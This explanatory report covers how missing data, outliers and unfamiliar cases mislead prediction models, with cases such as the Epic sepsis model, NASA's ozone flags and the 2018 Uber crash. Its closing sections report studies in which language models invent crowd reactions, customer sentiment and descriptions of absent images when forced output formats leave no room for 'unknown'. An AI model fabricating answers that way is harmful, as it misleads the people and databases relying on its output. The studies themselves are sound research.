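| Model | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
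| Neural network, with codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network, without codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, with codes | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, without codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

With the diagnosis codes as inputs, the neural network's AUROC fell by 0.204, leaving it little better than chance. It had not been trained on ICD-10 codes, so after the switch it could not use diagnoses such as diabetes or heart failure. Without the codes, its AUROC fell by 0.045. The logistic regression's AUROC fell by about 0.08 with or without the codes, so they don't explain its decline.

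A standard test would not have revealed this. When Yang and colleagues mixed all the years and split the patients at random, the neural network scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. The codes that caused most of the network's later decline made almost no difference to its accuracy in that test.

Testing habits also changed. Screening samples for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, fell by 86 per cent between the first and last periods. Doctors took fewer samples early in a patient's stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on when doctors take samples and order antibiotics, so a change in testing can alter the outcome a model has to predict as well as its inputs.

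### Did incomplete records cause the Epic model's failures?

The study by Yang and colleagues did not test Epic's own model, which has become a common example of AI failure. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, attributes that model's poor results in Michigan to bad data. He writes that the hospital's records were incomplete and inconsistently coded, and that laboratory values and vital signs were entered late or in fields the model could not read.

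*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, and it missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 per cent of patients. The abstract does not name incomplete records as a cause, so the study is a poor source for the claim that they were.

The researchers publicly linked the gap between their result and Epic's own figures of 76 to 83 per cent to issues in the model's development, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a team member objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Late or missing entries may still have worsened the model's performance, but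 Santoro's explanation needs separate evidence.

There is better evidence for a different data problem. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the sepsis model did no better than a coin toss when tested only on data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. The model may therefore have relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and those signs change when doctors change their habits.

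Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of boosted trees trained separately at each site. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four US health systems, but still many false alerts.

### A misleading validation score

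Even when the data don't change, a developer can create a mismatch by handling blanks one way when validating a model and another when using it. In the earlier example, a yes-or-no field always equals the outcome and is blank at random for half the records. Statisticians usually include the outcome when they impute values for a study. Doing so here fills every blank correctly, so the model's validation error is zero. In live use nobody knows the outcome yet, so the average squared error is 1/8, as before.

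Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, tested which combinations of methods give an honest score. They simulated 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 records for development and another 100,000 for validation. One of two input fields had 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its values missing, and the mechanism could differ between the two sets. They ran each scenario 100 times with these methods:

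- dropping incomplete records
- filling blanks with the mean or the most common category
- filling each blank with one estimate from the other field
- multiple imputation, with and without the outcome
- a separate model for each pattern of blanks

The right way to handle missing data depended on how the model would be used. If users must supply every field, developers should use complete data or multiple imputation that includes the outcome. Even then, the validation score was biased when a value's absence depended on the value itself. If users may leave fields blank, developers should handle blanks the same way during development, validation and use.

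How missing values were handled in validation had more effect on how accurately the score reflected the model's performance than how they were handled in development. Anyone checking an existing model should therefore handle missing values as its users will, even if its developers did something else.

Tsvetanova and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in the records of 6,600 lung-surgery patients, of whom 204 died within 90 days. Multiple imputation and filling each gap with a single estimate from the other fields gave similar scores, so using one in place of the other did little harm. Dropping incomplete records or filling gaps with the mean gave quite different scores from both. This dataset may understate the problem, because the registry had already removed fields with more than 20 per cent of values missing.

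Tsvetanova and colleagues ran simulations without deploying any models. They measured bias against the score each model got when validation used the intended deployment method, so a matching method had zero bias by definition. The simulations do show how much bias other combinations of methods can produce, and some of those combinations are in use. QRISK, a British model of heart disease risk, was developed using multiple imputation with the outcome included, but in practice it replaces missing values with averages.

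A developer could also choose the wrong method if the pattern of missing data in the validation set differs from the pattern in deployment. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) examines this problem.

### Whether to use absence as a predictor

Letting a model use the fact that a value is missing often improves its predictions. In simulations by Catoire and colleagues, methods that used the pattern of missing values had lower errors whenever that pattern carried information about the outcome. But the training and test data had the same missing-data mechanism, so the simulations didn't test what happens when the mechanism changes after deployment.

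In *DeepJoint*, Jeanselme, Peek and colleagues (2022) predicted the survival of 30,834 intensive-care patients from 17 laboratory tests. They compared patients admitted on weekdays with those admitted at weekends, when hospitals order tests differently. They trained one model on each group and tested both on the same patients. A neural network that received missing-value indicators and the time since each test predicted best in the setting it was trained on, but it was sensitive to the change of setting. A model that used only the latest results was less accurate and less sensitive to the change.

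Their own design also received the indicators, but during training it had to predict which tests doctors would order next, when, and with what results. It was about as robust as the model that used only the latest results, and more accurate. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one hospital and weekend patients differ from weekday patients in more ways than the tests they get.

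For the hospital with 1,000 patients, using the absence of a test result as a predictor reduces the sum of squared errors by 12.5 while testing habits hold, but raises it by 50.2 if everyone gets the test. The cruder model, which ignores absence, is therefore better if everyone will be tested for more than a fifth of the time that the model is in use.

Leaving out the indicator doesn't guarantee safety, because a flexible model can often recognise filled values anyway. Training a model to avoid fields that are often blank doesn't guarantee it either, because a field that was always available in training may go missing later, as *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) points out.

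Jeanselme and colleagues raise another objection, which applies even if nothing changes at first. If doctors trust a model that rates untested patients as low-risk, they may test fewer of them. The model's predictions then help produce the missing values it relies on.

### Checks that reveal a change

The simplest check is to track the share of missing values in each field over time. At the hospital, this would catch either failure immediately, because the share of patients without a result would go from 80 per cent to either 0 or 100. The count has to include placeholder codes and suspicious zeros, or the data from a broken feed that sends zeros will look complete.

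The overall rate of missing data can hide changes in individual sources. Suppose the 1,000 patients are split evenly between two wards that each test 100 people. Then one ward doubles its testing while the other ward's data feed fails. The hospital still has 200 results and the model still predicts 76 illnesses, but with 66 in the first ward and 10 in the second, instead of 38 in each. Separate rates for each ward, clinic, device or patient group would reveal the change.

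Rates vary more by chance in smaller groups. If the hospital tests about 20 per cent of patients, the rate will usually fall within 2.5 percentage points of that in a batch of 1,000, and within about 11 points in a batch of 50. Checking many fields also produces false alarms. Ötles and colleagues compared how often each of 8,070 inputs was present in two successive years. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 400 would have looked different by chance, so they applied a stricter test and found 116 that differed.

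The reasons data are missing can change while the missing rate stays the same, so tracking the rate would not detect the change. For example, the hospital might still test 200 patients but start choosing them at random. About 15 of the tested patients would then fall ill, although the model predicts 60, and about 61 of the untested patients would fall ill, although it predicts 16. To detect this, the hospital has to wait until the outcomes are known and compare them with the predictions separately for tested and untested patients.

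Developers can also test how a model handles such changes before it goes live. *Communication-constrained multiagent risk estimation* (2026) describes a simulated sore-throat clinic in which each of nine fields was blank 10 per cent of the time in training and about 30 per cent of the time in the stress tests. One test hid positive findings more often than negative ones. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026) sets up the opposite case. Half the training values are missing for reasons related to the data, and the test values are complete or missing at random, as they might be after an organisation automates its data collection. The hospital could run a similar test by blanking every blood result in a copy of its records and counting how many alarms remain.

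## How outliers and cases outside the categories are found and handled

Counting missing values does not detect incorrect ones. A recorded heart rate of 220 may be a typing error, a sensor fault or a true reading from a patient in danger. Outlier tests measure how far the value lies from the others, but they can't identify its cause. Someone has to investigate it or decide how to handle the value without knowing whether it is correct.

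### Why a common rule misses a heart rate of 220

A patient's seven resting heart rates, in beats per minute, are 62, 64, 65, 66, 68, 70 and 220. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Here the mean is 87.9 and the standard deviation is 58.3:

(220 − 87.9) / 58.3 = 2.27

The 220 passes because it raises the mean and standard deviation that the rule relies on. Without it, they would be 65.8 and 2.9.

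A wilder reading would pass too. Suppose n − 1 readings are identical and one is higher by D. The mean is then D/n above the identical readings, so the odd one lies D(n − 1)/n above the mean. The standard deviation is D/√n. Dividing one by the other gives the greatest distance from the mean, in standard deviations, that any reading can reach:

(n − 1) / √n

The three-deviation rule can't flag any reading in a sample of fewer than 11, however large the error. With seven readings, none can lie more than 2.27 standard deviations from the mean, so even a heart rate of 2,200 would pass.

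The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) resist this distortion. The median of the seven readings is 66. Their distances from it are 4, 2, 1, 0, 2, 4 and 154, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 2. Analysts usually multiply the MAD by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation for bell-shaped data, which gives 2.97 here. The reading of 220 is about 52 times that distance from the median. But the MAD fails if more than half the readings are identical, because it is then zero and every other reading counts as infinitely far away.

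Several outliers can also hide one another, which statisticians call masking. If the patient has two readings of 220, each lies only 1.62 standard deviations from the new mean. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a test for this situation, the generalized extreme Studentized deviate (ESD) test. It finds the value furthest from the mean, records its distance in standard deviations, removes it and repeats these steps up to a chosen number of times. Each distance has its own critical value, which depends on how many readings remain. The last distance to exceed its critical value determines the number of outliers.

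With two readings of 220, the first distance is 1.62, below its critical value of 2.13. The second distance is 2.27, above its critical value of 2.02, so the test identifies both readings as outliers. These critical values are approximate for such small samples.

Larger samples are more likely to contain extreme values by chance. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, calculate that a single reading from a bell-shaped distribution has a 0.135 per cent chance of lying at least three standard deviations above the mean. The chance rises to 5.3 per cent for the largest of 40 readings and 12.6 per cent for the largest of 100. They therefore advise strict, formal rules for discarding data and looser ones for picking out values to investigate.

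Their booklet also shows that an outlier test can miss most of the errors in a dataset. In an invented set of 20 measurements, 19 lie between 7.36 and 7.92 and one is 17.64. The 17.64 is 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, so the three-deviation rule catches it. But a wrongly set instrument produced both this error and three others that look normal. Investigating why the 17.64 occurred may reveal the other three, which would stay in the data if someone just deleted the outlier.

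### Checking ranges, related fields and whole records

A **range check** tests whether a value falls between two fixed limits. Limits of 20 and 250 beats per minute would reject a heart rate of 2,200 but not one of 220. Tighter limits would reject the 220, along with some accurate readings from real emergencies. Neither set of limits would catch a rate of 96 mistyped as 69.

A **cross-field check** compares values within a record. A heart rate of 180 is plausible during a race but alarming in a man whose record says he is asleep. The result may again be a pass or a fail, or it may be a distance that takes account of how the fields usually vary together. For two fields, the Mahalanobis distance is

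distance² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the two values in standard deviations from their means, and r is the correlation between the fields. If r is 0.9, a record that is two deviations above the mean on both fields has a distance of 2.1. A record that is two above on one and two below on the other has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is unusual alone.

*Interview of Joseph Farman* (Norton, 1999) describes how Farman, who oversaw ozone measurements at British stations in Antarctica, checked them against temperature. Large changes in ozone between October and December normally came with changes in temperature high in the atmosphere. If ozone jumped and the temperature did not, he went back to the dial readings and notebooks. Checking one field against another misses errors that leave the fields consistent, such as a complete set of results filed under the wrong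 patient.

An **isolation forest** takes whole records and measures how easily random cuts separate each one from the rest. The program picks a field at random, cuts it at a random point between its lowest and highest values, and repeats this within each part until every record is alone. It builds many such trees and averages the number of cuts each record needed:

score = 2^(−average cuts / c)

The constant c depends on the number of records and makes scores from different samples comparable. For the seven heart rates it is 3.19. The first cut falls at a random point between 62 and 220, so it has a 95 per cent chance of landing above 70 and isolating the 220. On average, isolating the 220 takes 1.05 cuts, which gives a score of 0.80, while isolating the 66 takes 4.47, which gives a score of 0.38. Scores near 1 suggest an outlier. A 69 typed for a 96 would fall between the 68 and the 70 and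 get a low score. A placeholder code that one clinic has entered hundreds of times may also go undetected, because the identical records form their own cluster.

**Out-of-distribution detection** scores how much an input to a model differs from the training data. One method measures how far a neural network's internal values for the input are from its values for the training examples. A simpler method uses the highest probability that a classifier assigns to any class, assuming that this probability is lower for unfamiliar inputs. Either method may catch an image of a hand sent to a model for chest X-rays. But a wrong age gets an ordinary score if that age is common in the training data, and so does any error that was already frequent there.

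None of these scores has a natural cutoff, and organisations often set one based on how many cases their reviewers have time to check. No cutoff will separate the mistyped 69 from a real 69, so finding that error requires other evidence, such as a second measurement or the original chart.

### What to do with an outlier

After a check flags the 220, an analyst has several options. The table shows how each would affect the patient's mean heart rate.

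| Choice | Mean | Reason to choose it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct it to 72, the figure on the bedside chart | 66.7 | The original source gives the true value | A guess may pass for a correction |
| Remove it | 65.8 | The reading is certainly wrong and nobody can recover the true one | If it was right, a real emergency disappears |
| Cap it at 100 | 70.7 | The reading was high, but its exact size is doubtful | The data now contain a value that nobody measured |
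| Give it a tenth of the normal weight | 68.4 | It may or may not be an error | The weight is arbitrary, and a real event almost vanishes |
| Keep it | 87.9 | The reading is true and belongs in the average | If it is an error, it dominates the result |
| Model it separately | 65.8 at rest, 220 in an episode | It comes from a different condition, such as a heart-rhythm disorder | One reading says little about that condition |

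An analyst who wants only a typical heart rate can avoid deciding whether to keep the 220 reading by using the median, which is 66 with it and 65.5 without it. Iglewicz and Hoaglin call this approach accommodation, because it limits the effect of outliers without identifying them. The median would be useless for an alarm system, which has to detect readings like the 220.

An analyst or language model cleaning a table should set the rule for handling outliers and cases that fit no category before seeing how it affects the result. Otherwise it is easy to pick the treatment that gives the expected answer. If several treatments are defensible, reporting the result under each shows how much it depends on the choice. Keeping the original value beside the altered one lets a later reader undo the change.

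As with incomplete records, a hospital can delete the 220 when it trains a model but must still make a prediction for the next patient who has one.

### How removal can erase a small group

Outlier rules flag values as suspect when they are far from the majority, so they tend to flag minorities whose values differ for good reasons. For example, a clinic might have heart rates for 950 adults and 50 newborns. The adults average 70 beats per minute and the newborns average 140, which is healthy at that age. Both groups have a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 10.

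| Rule applied to all 1,000 records | Upper limit | Newborns removed | Adults removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus or minus three standard deviations | 128 | About 44 of 50 | None |
| Median plus or minus three scaled MADs | 103 | All 50 | About 1 of 950 |

The median rule was much better at catching the faulty 220, but it does more damage here because it removes every newborn. Few people would question this in a cleaning log, because the rule removes only about 5 per cent of records overall.

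If a cleaning rule removes newborns' heart rates as outliers, a model trained on the remaining data learns nothing about newborns. Testing it on data cleaned with the same rule won't reveal the failure. In use, the model will evaluate a newborn's heart rate of 140 by adult standards.

The clinic could calculate limits separately for each age group. For newborns, three standard deviations either side of the mean would give a range of 110 to 170, which keeps nearly all of them. This works only if the record includes the field that explains the difference. Splitting the data also creates small samples, and in a group of fewer than 11 the three-deviation rule cannot flag anything. A simpler precaution is to count removals by age, sex, site and device before deleting anything, which would expose a removal rate of 100 per cent in one group and 0.1 per cent in another.

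### Did NASA delete the ozone hole?

The best-known story about discarded outliers concerns the ozone layer over Antarctica. In May 1985, Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep fall in springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay. NASA had been measuring ozone from a satellite since 1978 but had not announced the fall. *The Loss of '84 and the Surprise of '85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, gives the usual explanation that scientists had programmed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

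The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim had heard a similar story and asked NASA about it. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, printed the reply from Richard McPeters, head of the agency's ozone processing team. McPeters wrote that the software never threw data out. It flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units (the standard measure of the ozone overhead) as a possible error, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. The satellite instrument made some 50 million measurements a year, and a small fraction were always bad.

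According to McPeters, the team noticed a sudden increase in these flags in July 1984, while processing data from October 1983. They compared the readings with the only ground measurements they had, from the South Pole, which showed about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The ground measurements were wrong because the station's operators had used the wrong wavelengths, but nobody knew that yet.

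*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives the technical reason for the flags. The software calculated total ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. These covered totals from 200 to 650 units, so the software could not reliably process readings far outside that range. The team worked around this by extrapolating from the profiles for 200 and 250 units. New South Pole data confirmed the low readings in October 1984, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August. Farman's paper came out between the submission and the conference.

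Bhartia and McPeters date the processing to June 1984, but Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, dates it to August. Farman's account was more critical of NASA. A reader's comment under Schmidt's article quotes an interview in which Farman said the system had flagged about 70 per cent of one October's data and that "no-one was looking at it". But he also said that NASA had not deleted the readings and knew about them by about January 1985.

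McPeters and Bhartia were defending their own team's record, and Farman was describing work he had not taken part in. The conference summary is better evidence than anyone's memory, because the team submitted it months before Farman's paper appeared. It supports the view that NASA kept the low readings and examined them in 1984. But the flags excluded those readings from the normal results, so anyone who used only unflagged data would not have seen them.

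The charge of neglect fits an earlier episode better. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls working in 1978 for NASA's ozone team, which was reprocessing satellite data from 1970–71. He plotted where the software had failed to produce a usable value. Some failures were ozone levels below a minimum, which he remembers as 200 units, and most of these were over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without resolving the matter. Kleespies considers the low readings an early sign of ozone destruction. They may have been, but Bhartia and McPeters write that nobody knew at the time whether such readings were real or measurement errors.

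The delay in 1984 came mainly from the attempt to check the outliers. The team relied on a single outside source, which was faulty, and the Halley Bay data that would have exposed the fault were not in the international archive. Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellite data confirmed the low readings at Halley Bay. His letter went to a centre that didn't manage the satellite instruments, and the data he needed would not be processed for months.

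### Cases outside the categories

A satellite reading of 150 units is at least a number on the right scale. A classifier may receive a case for which it has no correct answer at all, like the broken rib sent to a program that knows only "pneumonia" and "healthy". Most classifiers compute a score for each category and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

P(category i) = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all categories

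These probabilities always add up to 1, so the program has to share them among the categories it knows. If an image scores 3 for "healthy" and 1 for "pneumonia", the program gives "healthy" a probability of 88 per cent. If the image of the broken rib scores −7 and −9, the result is the same, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. The 88 per cent therefore shows only that the image fits "healthy" better than "pneumonia", and it may fit both badly.

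A program that sends low-probability cases to a person would therefore miss this one. Giving each category its own yes-or-no probability would help, since scores of −7 and −9 would become about 0.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent, and the program could report that neither label fits. But this works only if unfamiliar images get low scores. A network trained only to tell two kinds of chest X-ray apart may give a high score to a different kind of image that shares some incidental feature with one of them.

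Developers can also add an "other" category. They then need examples of what belongs in it, although they can't collect examples of everything. They must decide what the system will do when it assigns this label.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her a pedestrian.

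| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
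| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg fit one of the system's categories, "pedestrian", but the system kept changing the label it gave her. It predicted where an object was going by combining the object's recent positions with a typical goal for its category, such as following the lane. When the label changed, the system discarded the recent positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road.

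The "other" label made matters worse. The system assigned no goal to objects with this label, so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The label meant that the system could not identify the object, but the car did not slow down in response. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a pedestrian's crossing only if it kept detecting her and labelling her as a pedestrian.

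The delay was critical because the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop, based on the speeds and braking limits that the NTSB gives. The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, when the system predicted that a "bicycle" would continue along the next lane. Only about 22 metres remained at 1.2 seconds, when the system placed her in the car's path.

Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had also programmed the system to delay braking for one second in an emergency. The operator got no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. The system reported no sensor or system failure during this time.

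The labels were only part of the cause. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber made this estimate itself, and its engineers already knew the details of the crash.

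## What language models write when there is nothing to report

Many organisations use language models to turn documents into database entries. The model has to fill in fixed fields, which may have no option for recording that the document doesn't contain the answer. Similarly, the X-ray program in the previous section couldn't report the broken rib because it could output only "pneumonia" or "healthy".

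A language model can write "I don't know" in ordinary prose, but whether it does so in a form depends on the form and the model. Some models fill in a field even when they are allowed to leave it empty.

### How a format can rule out "I don't know"

Developers use a schema to describe the output they want, usually in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. The schema sets each field's type and marks the required fields, which the model must fill. A required field might hold free text, a list with a minimum number of entries, or one value from a closed list such as "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

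If the schema is only part of the prompt, the model can still ignore it and reply in prose that it has no answer. Constrained decoding removes that option. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every token it could write next. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

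P(token, with schema) = P(token) / sum of P over the tokens the schema allows

Suppose a model has to record a customer's mood from a call that nobody transcribed, and that each possible answer is one token. The model gives "unknown" a probability of 96 per cent, "negative" 2 per cent, and "neutral" and "positive" 1 per cent each. If the schema allows only the last three, their probabilities become 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The database will then record half of such calls as "negative", without showing that the model gave "unknown" a probability of 96 per cent.

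The usual remedy is an escape value, such as "insufficient evidence" or null, the JSON marker for an empty value. In this example, adding "unknown" to the closed list would restore the original probabilities. It would help little if the model already gave "unknown" a low probability.

### The same question in three formats

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested how the output format changes what 13 language models write about missing evidence. The main inputs were 40 invented social-media posts with like and reply counts but no reply text. One post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies. The models had to describe how people were reacting, and any specific description was made up because they could not see what the replies said.

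Each model answered the same question in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was JSON in which every field allowed an escape value. The third was JSON that allowed no escape values and required an overall sentiment, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model invented a reaction.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
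|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
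| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each figure comes from 40 trials, except the two JSON figures for Opus, which come from 53. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when it wrote prose and in all 40 when its output had required fields. The 95 per cent intervals for those rates are 0 to 13 per cent and 91 to 100 per cent, so chance can't explain the difference.

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. That describes GPT-5.5 well, but not most of the other models. The nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already invented reactions in 91 per cent of prose trials on average, so required fields could add at most nine percentage points. The form had the opposite effect on Haiku, because the model refused to fill it in.

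The scoring also differed between formats, with a short program checking the JSON fields and another language model judging the prose. A second judge agreed with the first in 93 per cent of cases, but much of that agreement could arise by chance when most answers fall into one class. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Differences of a few points between prose and JSON may therefore come from the scoring, but scoring error is very unlikely to explain a gap between 2 and 100 per cent.

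### When models leave the escape value unused

GPT-5.5 used the escape values in every trial and Opus in 91 per cent. Eight of the nine open-weight models invented reactions in at least 92 per cent of trials. The ninth, Gemma 4 26B, did so in 60 per cent, a lower rate than in prose. Usman therefore overstates the result in writing that all nine ignored the escape values.

To test whether the models had treated the escape value as optional, Usman ran five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding, which guaranteed that "insufficient evidence" or null was a legal next token. All five invented reactions in every trial. Over 200 trials, none used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction. They used it 12 times for a less important field, the level of controversy.

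A typical output of this kind gave the sentiment as positive, listed three themes, quoted a reaction that nobody had written and then recorded the controversy as "insufficient evidence". Usman infers that the models avoid this escape value where it would take the place of an answer. The counts support this only weakly, because all 12 uses of the value came from two of the five models. They do show that a model can almost never pick an escape value even when the schema offers one.

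### Which fields collect invented answers

For a second set of inputs, Usman wrote 20 support tickets that listed details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, with a note that the call had not been transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented something in all 20 trials when the form had required fields, but invented nothing when it answered in prose or when the form offered escape values.

The model chose a customer sentiment from the closed list in all 20 trials, typically "frustrated". It invented complaints in 3 trials but never invented a customer quote, because the quote went in a text field, where it could write "no quote available", which a closed list doesn't allow. This disclaimer can still cause errors later, since a program that counts non-empty quotes will include it.

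The three Claude models invented nothing about the customers in any format. Sonnet, which had made up the mood of a crowd in 90 per cent of trials, refused all 20 times to do the same for one person. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage inventing a person's words more strongly than summarising a crowd. The ticket form also required a word-for-word quote, which may have made the missing evidence more obvious. Either way, Sonnet's result on tickets would have been a poor predictor of its behaviour on posts.

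When the tickets did include a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials. The missing call therefore caused their refusals, not a general tendency to refuse to fill in forms.

### A faulty schema and a repaired one

The table shows a schema much like the one for the tickets, with a repaired version beside it.

| Field | Faulty schema | Repaired schema |
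|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment | Required: "satisfied", "neutral" or "frustrated" | Required: "satisfied", "neutral", "frustrated" or "insufficient evidence" |
| Main complaints | Required: a list of at least one | Required: a list, which may be empty, or null |
| Representative quote | Required: text | Required: text or null |
| Transcript available | No such field | Yes or no, set by the software that loads the call |

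The repaired fields are still required, so the model has to write something in each one. If it could omit a field, nobody could tell a deliberate blank from an oversight. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models copy data from PDF files into JSON, scores these cases separately. It counts leaving out a value the document contains as an omission, and supplying a value where the correct entry is null as a hallucination.

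The complaints field needs to allow both an empty list and null. An empty list means the customer made no complaint, while null means nobody can tell. Without that distinction, an untranscribed call would look like a call from a satisfied customer, much as an unticked box on a health questionnaire can look like a "no".

Many tests of structured output don't cover this problem. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) used 995 messages that all contained every value the schema asked for. To compare prompting methods, it deducted two points for a missing value and one for text that deviated from the correct value. This scoring is reasonable when the answer is always there, but on incomplete documents it would favour prompts that produce guesses.

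Correct formatting is also weak evidence of correct content. In one of the five subject areas that Ferguson and colleagues tested, 90 per cent of outputs were valid JSON but only 12.5 per cent of fields passed the accuracy check.

Usman proposes an automatic check that flags every required closed list that has no escape value. The check takes little effort and would have caught the faulty schema above, but it won't help if the model doesn't use the escape values it has. In that case, the software can check whether a transcript exists before it sends the ticket, and enter null itself if there is none.

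### Instructions not to guess, and refusals that break the pipeline

A developer might instead tell the model not to guess. Usman tried an instruction that forbade the model from inferring sentiment and required it to say plainly when there were no reactions to read. In an earlier version of the prose task, the instruction cut the share of invented reactions from 39 to 4 per cent.

With required fields, the same instruction made no difference to four of the six models tested: GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models. Phi-4 invented a reaction every time without the instruction, but returned null in every field with it. Opus's rate of invention stayed low. Each model had only 10 trials with the instruction, and 10 inventions out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as 72 per cent, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. But a team that tests such an instruction with prose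 output can't assume that it will still work after a switch to JSON.

Refusals avoid invented data but break the output format. With required fields, Haiku answered the social-media question in prose in all 40 trials, and Opus did so in 39 of 53. Software that expects JSON will treat those replies as errors. Only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both problems.

An error message is better than a false entry, provided somebody follows it up. Many systems instead fill the gap automatically. In the imputation experiment by Mangussi and colleagues, for example, a program inserted column means after three failed attempts. A ticket system that enters "neutral" after a failed call would replace the model's refusal with a false entry, without any warning.

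Opus refused in a better way on the support tickets, returning JSON of its own design with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. This still broke the required schema, but a developer could easily write software to recognise it.

Usman tested the Claude models and GPT-5.5 only with a schema in the prompt, which let them refuse in prose. Haiku's rate of zero may not hold under constrained decoding, which blocks the prose it used to refuse. The frontier models also ran inside their makers' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. *PhantomFill* has one author and uses invented inputs and only two kinds of document, so it is better evidence that the failure exists than of how often it occurs in working systems.

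### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

The missing input can also be an image. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models without any picture. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays and skin complaints to birds, circuits and licence plates. GPT-5 judged the answers, and any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a "mirage".

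The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described the absent images more than 60 per cent of the time. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a chest X-ray, reporting no abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

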